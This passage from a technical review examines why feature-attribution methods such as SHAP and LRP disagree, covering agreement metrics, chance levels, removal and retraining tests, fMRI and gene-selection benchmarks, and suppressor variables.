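With $k = 3$, both lists contain $x_1$ and $x_2$, so top-k agreement is 2/3. Of these two features, only $x_1$ has the same rank in both lists and only $x_2$ has the same sign. Rank agreement and sign agreement are therefore both 1/3, and signed rank agreement is 0. The squared rank differences add up to 6, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Both methods put eight of the ten feature pairs in the same order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.8. Scores for this one pair of explanations range from 0 to 0.8, depending on the measure.

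### Agreement by chance

Two random lists of $k$ features out of $d$ share $k/d$ of their entries on average, because each feature in one list has a probability of $k/d$ of being in the other. Top-5 lists therefore overlap by 5/7 with 7 features but by only 1/4 with 20. The other measures have different chance levels:

| Measure | Chance level | 7 features, $k = 5$ | 20 features, $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
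| Top-k agreement | $k/d$ | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement (random signs) | $k/2d$ | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | $1/d$ | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Signed rank agreement (random signs) | $1/2d$ | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Krishna and colleagues compared the top 5 features on one dataset that has only 7. Two lists of five out of seven must share at least three features, so top-k agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Two random lists have an agreement of 0.8 or more 52% of the time. They count an average below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, but on this dataset that threshold is barely above the average for random lists.

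A simple correction subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by 1 minus the chance level, so that chance-level agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. A top-5 agreement of 0.8 becomes 0.30 with 7 features and 0.73 with 20.

Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement on a dataset with 20 features than on one with 7, and suggest that this is because more features allow more possible orderings. Chance probably explains part of the difference, since the rank agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 with 7 features to 0.05 with 20. They also tested four datasets with 7 to 128 features, using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP matched the other methods much less well on the largest dataset.

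### Near-ties and cut-offs

Ranks discard the distances between attributions, so tiny differences can look like serious disagreement. Suppose one method gives five features 0.50, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.50, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. No feature's attribution differs by more than 0.03, and the Pearson correlation between the values is 0.99. But the rank correlation is 0, and top-2 agreement is 1/2. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a Pearson correlation of 1 and very different ranks.

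KernelSHAP's estimates vary slightly with the random seed, so two runs can rank features with nearly equal attributions differently. An analyst comparing KernelSHAP with LRP should therefore first measure how well two KernelSHAP runs agree. If their rank correlation is only 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 with LRP reflects little disagreement beyond what changing the seed produces.

A fixed $k$ can also exclude a word that scores almost as high as one it includes, as Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) point out in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and compared six attribution methods. They selected the peaks in each explanation instead of fixing $k$. A peak is a word with a higher attribution than both its neighbours and the average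 word. A version of SHAP produced an average of 4.5 peaks per example, while integrated gradients produced 7.3.

Using peaks raised agreement only slightly, by 0.02 for gradient times input and 0.01 for integrated gradients, compared with a fixed $k$ of 4, the average number of words that human annotators had highlighted. Above $k = 5$ there was no improvement. On the agreement measure used, two methods whose lists share no words still score 0.5. The approach also suits only data with a natural order, unlike a table of patient records, where a column's neighbours are arbitrary.

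### Six methods on four datasets

The benchmark by Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Two of the datasets were tabular. COMPAS describes criminal defendants with 7 features. A small ReLU network used these to predict the risk score from a commercial program that judges use. German Credit describes borrowers with 20 features. The other datasets were news texts, which a recurrent network sorted into four categories, and photographs, which ResNet-18 labelled.

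On COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. On average, though, methods agreed more when they measured similar quantities. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and both measure a slope. Gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, and both multiply a slope by the input or by its distance from a reference. Pairs with one method from each group agreed much less.

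Scores were lower on the news texts. With $k = 11$, about a quarter of the average text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which is poor, although the chance level is only about 0.02. Top-k agreement between plain gradients and gradient times input was 0.61, against a chance level of roughly 0.25. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.27, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.11.

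On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored image regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, a top-k agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the image units could affect disagreement. This is plausible, but the two groups also used different methods, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the units or the methods caused the difference.

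Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural networks than for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so different methods produce different errors. These errors may add to the disagreement, but they can't be its root cause, because methods disagree even when their attributions are exact. In logistic regression, the logit is linear, so gradient methods can calculate their attributions exactly, but plain gradients return $w_i$ while gradient times input returns $w_i x_i$.

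These results don't give a general rate of disagreement. Kamp and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern on their language model. SHAP and LIME agreed most, and pairs that included gradient times input or integrated gradients agreed least.

### Gradient times input as a stand-in for LRP

The benchmark did not include LRP, but its results for gradient times input apply exactly to LRP-0 on the COMPAS and German Credit dense ReLU networks, provided that LRP starts from the logit and includes the biases in its denominators. Sarpong and Commey restrict the equivalence to networks without biases, which is stricter than necessary. If the network has a single logit, using the gradient of the probability instead of the logit leaves the features' ranks and signs unchanged, because the sigmoid multiplies every feature's gradient by the same positive factor.

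The results carry over approximately to LRP-epsilon with a small constant, but not to LRP-gamma or the alpha-beta rule. They are also weak evidence about LRP on the news texts, because the recurrent network's gates multiply computed quantities together. On ResNet-18 they would apply at most when LRP-0 is used in every layer, while image studies usually combine several rules. The benchmark therefore supports only the narrow expectation that LRP-0 will agree better with integrated gradients than with plain gradients on tabular datasets like COMPAS.

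### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people (24 according to the paper's first version) to compare explanations of the COMPAS network. They showed each participant five pairs of explanations, chosen because they conflicted. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. Their most common reasons for preferring KernelSHAP were that it suits tabular data and that they knew it better. If people treat LRP the same way, they will usually choose SHAP when the two conflict, but for reasons that have little to do with the network.

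One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. It could be, but unless the inputs were standardized, multiplying by the input would also give age more weight, because an age in years is a much larger number than a code of 0 or 1.

The paper reports that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or showed uncertainty about how to resolve a disagreement. That figure is based on only the 14 people who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb and five had no clear approach. The other two would use a metric of fidelity to the model, but such metrics can also conflict, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) discusses. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric often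 came last on another.

### Five specification choices

In their survey of July 2026, Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to five choices that each method makes, often without stating them. Applied to marginal SHAP and LRP, the choices are:

| Choice | Question | Marginal SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does the model output when features are absent? | Average over background rows | None |
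| Reference | Compared with what? | Background data | Zero, built in |
| Path | By what route from the reference to the input? | None (averages over orders of adding features) | None |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs does the method try? | Hybrids of the input and background rows | None |
| Conservation rule | What does the method pass back through the network? | None (DeepSHAP has one) | Relevance, divided by a propagation rule |

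The survey's central principle is that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects differences in those choices. The COMPAS results fit this principle, as do the simulations in which changing only the reference changed the attributions.

As worded, though, the principle omits the conservation rule. A disagreement between LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ could therefore count as information about the network, even though that rule may be the cause. For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with positive inputs, the alpha-beta rule gave $x_2$ two fifths of the credit for an output that $x_2$ cannot change.

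The principle is also too strict. Sarpong and Commey write that the five choices determine an attribution. If so, two methods that share all five can differ only through approximation error, so their disagreement would reveal nothing about the model. Comparing methods that differ in a known way is more useful. If a network is linear over all the combinations of actual and reference values, exact SHAP with a zero reference and LRP-0 with the biases in the denominators both give each feature $w_i x_i$. Any difference between them shows that the network is not linear over those combinations. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (3, 2), they differed because the neuron switches off when $x_1$ is absent.

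Sarpong and Commey also misreport the benchmark, writing that the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5 across its six methods and four tasks. Krishna and colleagues report averages and distributions for individual pairs of methods, but no overall median. They use 0.5 as a threshold, counting any rank correlation below it as non-trivial disagreement. Correlations between pairs ranged from 0.001 to 0.90 on photographs alone, so a single median would describe few of them.

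### Investigating a disagreement between SHAP and LRP

The survey proposes a procedure for investigating disagreements. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their value functions and references, and then measures each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if everything matches.

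SHAP and LRP can pass the first check because both can explain the same logit of the same network. If SHAP treats image regions as its features, the analyst can sum the signed relevances of the pixels in each region before comparing the two methods.

SHAP and LRP can't fully pass the second check, because LRP has no value function. But the analyst can bring their references closer together by centring the inputs or giving SHAP a reference of zero. In the five-feature example, centring changes the LRP-0 attributions to −5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are the SHAP values. All six agreement measures rise to 1, so the difference in references had caused all of the disagreement.

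The third check, mainly for SHAP, is to rerun KernelSHAP with more samples and different seeds, which shows how much of the ranking is noise. LRP has no sampling error, but the constant in its epsilon rule can affect the result, so the calculation is worth repeating with a smaller constant.

Taken literally, the procedure never allows SHAP and LRP to disagree substantively, because they always fail the second check. This is a sensible warning against concluding that one of them must be wrong, but the analyst can still look for the cause of the disagreement. If it remains after centring and with a larger sample, the next step is to run LRP-0 alongside the rule the study used. If LRP-0 agrees with SHAP, the propagation rule was the cause. If LRP-0 also differs from SHAP, the network probably responds nonlinearly to features, and a plot of its output as one or two features change can show how.

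### A checklist for reporting

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. For a comparison of SHAP with LRP, the items would cover:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | The network, its training data, and whether both methods explain the logit or the probability |
| R2. Features and display | What counts as a feature, and whether attributions are signed, absolute or rescaled |
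| R3. Reference | SHAP's background data, and where zero lies in the inputs that LRP uses |
| R4. Value function | Marginal or conditional for SHAP, none for LRP |
| R5. Path or sampling design | How KernelSHAP draws subsets, and how many |
| R6. Axioms | Which properties hold, such as whether relevances add up to the logit |
| R7. Approximation | Random seeds and the variation between runs |
| R8. Sanity check | Whether attributions change when random weights replace the trained ones, or after training on shuffled labels |
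| R9. Evaluation | At least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability |
| R10. Known failures | Problems likely in this setting, such as correlated features |

The survey's completed example for a credit-risk model is only a paragraph long, so the checklist is not a heavy burden. However, no item covers the LRP propagation rule, even though the conservation rule is one of the survey's five choices. A researcher could complete all ten items without reporting which rule was used in which layer, the size of $\varepsilon$ or $\gamma$, or whether the denominators included the bias. Nobody could reproduce the relevances without these details, which would fit best under R5.

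### The case for consistent top features

A bank that has to give an applicant the main reasons for a refusal needs a short list, and it would be awkward if another standard method produced a different one. A precise account of why the two explanations differ is of limited use to the bank. In the interviews, 21 of the 25 data scientists called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information" they used. One accepted that values differ between methods but still wanted the methods to give consistent insights.

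Schwarzschild and colleagues take this need as their starting point and change the network instead of the explanations. During training, they reward the network for accuracy and also for agreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients. They measure agreement by a mixture of Pearson and rank correlation, because either one can mislead by itself. Near-ties can make the rank correlation low, while attributions of the same size but with different signs can make the Pearson correlation low. (Their printed formula adds the correlations to a loss that training minimizes, which would reward disagreement, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

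On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between plain and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above the chance level of 50%, to 79%. Accuracy on an electricity dataset fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets tested.

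Training a network so that attribution methods agree is a reasonable option for a company building a new model whose decisions it will have to explain. Schwarzschild and colleagues claim only that agreement makes the choice of method matter less, not that it makes a network more interpretable in itself. Retraining can't help a physicist who wants to understand an existing network, because it would produce a different one. After training has rewarded agreement, that agreement is also no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

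Another way to get a consistent list is to decide first what an explanation is for and then choose the method that best serves that purpose, as Krishna and colleagues suggest. A bank that wants to tell applicants how they differ from successful ones could use SHAP for everyone, with successful applicants as the background data. Every list would then be based on the same comparison, whether or not LRP would have produced the same list.

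Training for agreement may also reduce disagreement less between SHAP and LRP than between the methods in the experiment. Schwarzschild and colleagues expect it to push the network towards a linear function, which would reduce the differences that come from curvature and interactions. SHAP and LRP would still differ because they use different references. In the five-feature model, which is already linear, SHAP and LRP-0 still disagreed about the top three features and about the sign of the most important one.

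## Removal tests on brain-scan classifiers

When SHAP and LRP rank features differently, a removal test is one way to choose between them. The analyst hides the features that each method ranks highest and sees which set changes the network's output more. The values used to replace the hidden features can determine the result. On networks that infer mental states from brain scans, both methods passed such a test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

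### The scans and the networks

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, used three datasets from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen:

| Dataset | People | States the network distinguishes | Mean test accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
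| Movement | 44 | Left hand, right hand, left foot, right foot, tongue | 96.2% | 20% |
| Working memory | 44 | Seeing bodies, faces, places or tools | 77.8% | 25% |
| Heat and rejection | 58 | Heat on the forearm, thinking about an ex-partner | 89.3% | 50% |

Each input is a three-dimensional map of one trial, with one number per voxel (a small block of the brain) that estimates how far activity there rose or fell compared with rest. The networks have three or four convolutional layers with ReLUs, followed by a dense output layer. For each dataset, Thomas and colleagues trained ten copies with different random seeds and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

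They then explained the same networks with nine attribution methods. DeepSHAP, which the paper calls DeepLIFT SHAP, used 50 random samples from the data as references. LRP used LRP-0 in the output layer and LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 0.25$ in the convolutional layers. The gamma rule was not ideal for the first layer, because its inputs are negative where activity is below the resting level.

### Hiding voxels until accuracy reaches chance

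For each method, Thomas and colleagues set the voxels with the highest attributions to zero. They raised the share of zeroed voxels from 0% to 50% and recorded the share at which the classifier's accuracy first fell to chance. A method's explanations count as more faithful if this happens at a lower share.

Accuracy fell to chance sooner with DeepSHAP, LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient times input than with the four other methods, which were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM. The paper plots the shares without listing them. Its statistical model compares every method with DeepLIFT, so it doesn't directly estimate the gap between DeepSHAP and LRP. The verdicts for four of the methods were:

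| Check | DeepSHAP | LRP | Gradient times input | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Match with brain mapping | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Changes after training on shuffled labels | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Changes with random weights | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Checks passed | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Hiding the top voxels sometimes pushed accuracy below chance, which can only happen if the network still responds to something in the scan. The attributions were for the true state, so hiding these voxels removes the evidence for that state and leaves the evidence for the others. Thomas and colleagues' interpretation of chance accuracy, that the scan no longer contains any information the network relies on, is therefore too strong.

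Plain gradients also do poorly partly because the benchmark uses the absolute value of the gradient, so the top voxels include some that lower the score of the true state. Hiding those voxels raises that score. DeepSHAP and LRP give them negative attributions, which puts them last in the removal order.

### The match with brain mapping

The second standard was independent evidence about which parts of the brain are active in each state. One source was a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, which tests each voxel separately. The other was NeuroQuery, a tool that uses the results of 13,459 published studies to predict where activity should appear. Thomas and colleagues scored how well the attribution maps matched this evidence by mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one map from another, even if their relation is not linear.

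The five methods that passed the removal test all failed this one, and the other four passed it. In scans of people looking at faces, most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, which is known to respond to faces, but DeepSHAP marked only a small part of it. The statistical analysis also found activity in several other regions, which plain gradients showed but LRP did not.

Thomas and colleagues attribute the conflict to redundancy. Neighbouring voxels carry much the same information, so a network can identify a state from a few of them. A faithful explanation then shows only those few, while brain mapping finds the whole cluster. This is a good reason not to judge SHAP or LRP by how closely their maps match known brain regions. But redundancy doesn't fully explain why gradients match better, because a voxel the network doesn't use also has a gradient of zero. Gradients can differ from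 LRP at voxels the network uses when their activity is close to the resting level, because LRP multiplies by the input, which makes the relevance small.

SHAP and LRP fell into the same group under both standards. Only the last two checks, random weights and shuffled labels, separated them. DeepSHAP's maps changed more than LRP's in these checks, and Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP partly for this reason. In a linear model, LRP-0 gives little relevance to inputs near zero whatever the weights, which makes its maps for different networks more alike. But DeepSHAP does the same for inputs near the average of its references, so this can't fully explain the difference.

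The results on these two checks also seem less stable than those on the others. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2022), an earlier version of the benchmark, used different network settings. It found the same conflict between the removal test and brain mapping, but DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did well on the last two checks, which they failed in the 2023 version. LRP did comparatively badly in both versions.

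### How the replacement value picks the winner

The linear classifier $0.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 5$ has a logit of 2.5 at (11, 1). With feature means of 10 and 0, LRP-0 ranks $x_1$ first and SHAP ranks $x_2$ first. A removal test can support either ranking:

| Replacement | Logit with $x_1$ hidden (LRP-0's choice) | Logit with $x_2$ hidden (SHAP's choice) | Larger fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | 0.5 | LRP-0 |
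| Mean | 2 | 0.5 | SHAP |

In any linear model, replacing feature $x_i$ with a reference value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. This drop equals the LRP-0 relevance (with the bias in the denominator) when the reference is zero, and the SHAP value when it is the mean. Each method therefore gives the best order of removal for its own reference, and the test result depends only on which reference the analyst chose. The jet study masked most features with their means, which favored SHAP for the same reason.

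*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a linear model, gradient times input gives the order that lowers the output fastest when the test sets the hidden features to zero. The paper also states that plain gradients give the best order when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to those features. This second result is backwards. Such noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, which raises the output if the feature's weight is positive, so the paper's order is the worst one. It would be the best if the test subtracted the noise.

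The problem extends beyond linear models. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, ResNet-50, and the ranking changed depending on what replaced the removed parts of the image. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found a case involving LRP in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. When they hid the most influential image regions first and filled the gaps from other training images, integrated gradients came first and LRP second. When an image generator filled the gaps, LRP came first and integrated gradients last. They also hid the least influential regions first, which should barely change the output if the explanation is good. In that test, LRP came first with training images and integrated gradients came first with the generator.

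Blücher and colleagues proposed a score that combines both orders of removal, and reported consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding regions. Picard and colleagues tried the score with a wider range of replacements and found that the rankings still changed with the replacement used. No replacement they tested both removed the information and left an image similar to the network's training images, although one they designed for each network came closest.

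Even a small mismatch between references can change a test's result. *AttributionLab* (2023) used synthetic images whose background had a colour value of 20, where black is 0. Integrated gradients failed a faithfulness test with black as the reference but passed with the true background colour. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a similar effect inside language models. Strong gradient methods did well when the test swapped in values from another input, but much less well when it set values to zero. With zeros, AttnLRP did much better than a method called EG.

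In the brain-scan benchmark, zero represents resting-level activity. LRP-0 also uses zero as its baseline, although the gamma rule makes the match only partial. DeepSHAP uses other scans as its baseline. A visual area that is active whenever people look at pictures can therefore get high relevance from LRP-0 but little from DeepSHAP, and setting it to zero changes the input a lot. The test probably favoured LRP, which makes DeepSHAP's pass slightly more impressive. Repeating it with each voxel's average as the replacement would show how much the choice of zero mattered.

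### Conditions for a fair test

A removal test can still help if one ranking does better with both zero and the mean as replacements, since the reference then can't be the only reason. Neither ranking would pass this stricter test for the linear classifier above, which is the right result because neither is wrong.

The removal test also needs a random removal order for comparison, which the brain-scan benchmark did not include. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) examined a test that crops an image to the smallest rectangle around its top-ranked pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The cropping test clearly distinguished real attribution methods from randomly chosen pixels for only one classifier, a vision transformer.

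Both methods should also use the same kind of ranking, either local (one per recording) or global (one for all recordings). *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applied LRP to a network that classifies EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Hiding channels in the order of each recording's own relevances produced an average score of 0.804, where higher means a larger effect on the output. Using one global LRP order for all 596 recordings produced 0.393, and random removal produced about 0.05. Testing local SHAP values against a global LRP ranking would therefore put LRP at a large disadvantage.

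A removal test scores only the order of the features, so SHAP and LRP get the same score if they rank the features identically, even if their attributions differ greatly in size. The score also depends on whether the test hides the top features or keeps only those, which Sarpong and Commey list as separate measures called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If either of two features is enough for a prediction, each looks unimportant when it alone is hidden, because the prediction doesn't change, but fully sufficient when it is the only feature kept.

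### Genes chosen by LRP and GradientSHAP

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of deep learning-based feature selection for single-cell RNA sequencing data analysis*, judged feature rankings by how well a new classifier performed with the top-ranked features. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and the classifier's task is to identify the cell's type. Huang and colleagues drew 400 datasets from two large collections of cells, one mouse and one human. The datasets varied in the number of cell types (5 to 20), the number of cells per type and the balance between common and rare types.

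They trained a network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 neurons on half of each dataset. They calculated attributions, added each gene's scores over all cells of a type, and ranked the genes for that type. The top 5, 10 or 20 genes for every type formed the selected set, so 20 types with 10 genes each gave at most 200 genes. Two standard classifiers used only these genes to identify the cells in the other half. One assigns each cell the most common type among its seven nearest neighbours, and the other is a support vector machine.

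Among the 12 selection methods compared, genes from LRP, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and feature ablation gave higher F1 scores in most cases than genes from the other eight. (The F1 score is 1 if a classifier finds every cell of a type with no false alarms.) The lead of the network-based methods was clearer with 15 or 20 cell types. Specificity was high for every method, so the differences came mainly from sensitivity, the share of a type's cells that the classifier found. Huang and colleagues plot the F1 scores but do not list them. In a separate test on colon tissue, genes from all the methods distinguished healthy samples from inflamed ones about equally well.

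LRP and GradientSHAP were both in the leading group, and their lists of the top 500 and 1,000 genes overlapped heavily, so either method should work for a biologist who needs a short list of marker genes. The attributions themselves are less directly comparable, because the LRP software did not support the leaky ReLU in the first hidden layer and LRP therefore explained a variant of the network with an ordinary ReLU there.

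Feature ablation, which did about as well, is a removal test used as an attribution method. It sets one gene at a time to zero and records the change in the output. Zero is a natural replacement here because it means the sequencing detected no activity from that gene.

### Retraining on the selected features

A good F1 score shows that the selected genes contain useful information about cell types, but not that the original network used them. If two genes always have the same activity and the network uses only the first, a ranking that wrongly puts the second on top gives a new classifier the same information and gets the same F1 score. Hiding the second gene in the original network would reveal the mistake, because the output wouldn't change. The Wilcoxon test, which compares gene activity between cell types without any network, selected genes that overlapped quite well with those of LRP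 and GradientSHAP. A ranking can therefore score well here without containing any information about a network.

Retraining became a common way to evaluate attributions because hiding features can lower a network's accuracy simply because it was never trained on inputs with gaps. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but was 63.53% after retraining on the altered photographs. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs. They therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which hides the top-ranked features in all the training and test data, trains a new network and measures its accuracy.

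ROAR removes one source of error, but the network it tests is not the one that the attributions explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a large fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed features. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), which applies ROAR to KernelSHAP, notes that ROAR assesses which variables matter for accuracy, not which ones matter for a specific prediction. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as a guide to the key features of a dataset.

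Removing features with and without retraining can give very different results, as Hooker and colleagues' own example shows. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained any signal, and deliberately ranked the other 12 first. Hiding those 12 quickly reduced the accuracy of a trained linear model, but models retrained under ROAR lost no accuracy until the four informative features began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining made a bad ranking look good. But all 16 features share a strong noise signal, so the trained model could use the 12 to cancel noise in the other four. If it did, the test without retraining correctly showed that the model relied on the 12 features, and ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model could do without them.

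For the same reason, a poor ROAR score is weak evidence against SHAP. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested DeepSHAP on small photographs and found no drop in accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed. The retrained networks could get the same information from the remaining pixels, whether or not the original network had used those pixels.

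The shape of the hidden area also affects the result. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) hid half of each bird photograph and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the hidden pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle, although neither choice used any information about a network. Blurring the attribution maps, which can't add information about the network either, improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. An LRP rule that produces smooth heatmaps could therefore score better than a SHAP method that highlights scattered pixels, even if both describe the original network equally well.

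## When SHAP and LRP agree and the reading is still wrong

SHAP and LRP can give identical and correct attributions to a feature that has no association with the target. Suppose one sensor records $x_1 = s + n$, where $s$ is a signal and $n$ is noise, and a second sensor records only the noise, $x_2 = n$. If the target is $s$, the exact model is

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2$$

Let $s$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $n$ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The sign of $x_1$ alone predicts $s$ correctly 69% of the time, and $x_2$ alone does no better than guessing, but using both predicts $s$ correctly every time. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target, but a model can use it to cancel noise in another feature.

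### The suppressor's share of the credit

Both features average zero, so SHAP and LRP have the same reference point. At (3, 2), where the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, marginal SHAP and LRP-0 both attribute 3 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. Both methods attribute $-x_2$ to $x_2$ for every input. The mean absolute attribution is 1.60 for $x_2$ and 1.79 for $x_1$, so a feature that contains only noise accounts for almost half of the total attribution in either bar chart.

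The attributions describe the model correctly, since raising $x_2$ by 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by 1. But it is wrong to conclude that $x_2$ carries information about the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that the model's weights can lead readers to the same mistake, because weights of 1 and −1 suggest that the two features contribute equally.

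A suppressor can even rank first. If two sensors both record $s + n$ and the model gives each a weight of 0.5, each sensor's mean absolute attribution is 0.90, while the suppressor's remains 1.60.

A removal test doesn't reveal the problem either. Replacing $x_2$ with its mean lowers the original model's accuracy from 100% to 69%, which seems to confirm that the feature is important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that removal and permutation tests both assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

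Conditional SHAP doesn't solve the problem either. At (3, 2), knowing only $x_2$ leaves the expected output at 0, and knowing only $x_1$ raises it to 0.64. Adding $x_2$ after $x_1$ raises it from 0.64 to 1. Averaged over the two orders, $x_2$ gets half of that gain, or 0.18. Marginal SHAP gave it −2. The two values have opposite signs, but neither method gives the suppressor zero.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of a suppressor, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model adjusts for age. A doctor who sees a large attribution for age might wrongly conclude either that age is a risk factor or that the model is unreliable because age is known to be irrelevant.

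### A benchmark with known suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested many attribution methods on artificial 8 × 8 pixel images from two classes. The class signal occupied the upper left and lower left. A distractor, which varied from image to image regardless of class, occupied the upper left and upper right. Every pixel also contained correlated background noise. The upper right therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

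Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect. They scored the attribution methods by AUC, here the probability that a random signal pixel gets a larger absolute attribution than a random pixel without signal.

LIME and two permutation measures levelled off at around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP and LRP did moderately well; the paper plots their scores but doesn't list them. On average over many images, SHAP, LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) all assigned considerable importance to the upper right, even when the signal was strongest. LRP assigned that area about as much importance as the upper left and much more than the lower left, which contained signal but no distractor.

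The study is good evidence that both methods credit suppressors, but weaker evidence of how closely they agree. The researchers applied SHAP to a logistic regression and LRP to a separately trained single-layer network with slightly different weights. They also used a SHAP setting that accounts for correlations between features, so they didn't test marginal SHAP. For single images, the text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether SHAP highlighted the right half.

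Four methods came close to a perfect score with the strongest signal. The simplest calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the two-sensor example, this covariance is zero for $x_2$, because the output equals the signal and the signal is independent of the noise. Another of the four, PatternAttribution, is related to LRP and uses the training data to estimate which part of each input is signal. It would attribute the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$.

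But Wilming and colleagues note that in these data, the covariance between each pixel and the class label is enough to find the signal. Calculating that covariance doesn't require a classifier, so a perfect score on this benchmark is not evidence that a method has explained a classifier. PatternAttribution's explanations of single images had a similar weakness, since they closely matched its average explanation over all images and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain.

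### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, a well-known success for the method. The watermark was more common in one class than in the other, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

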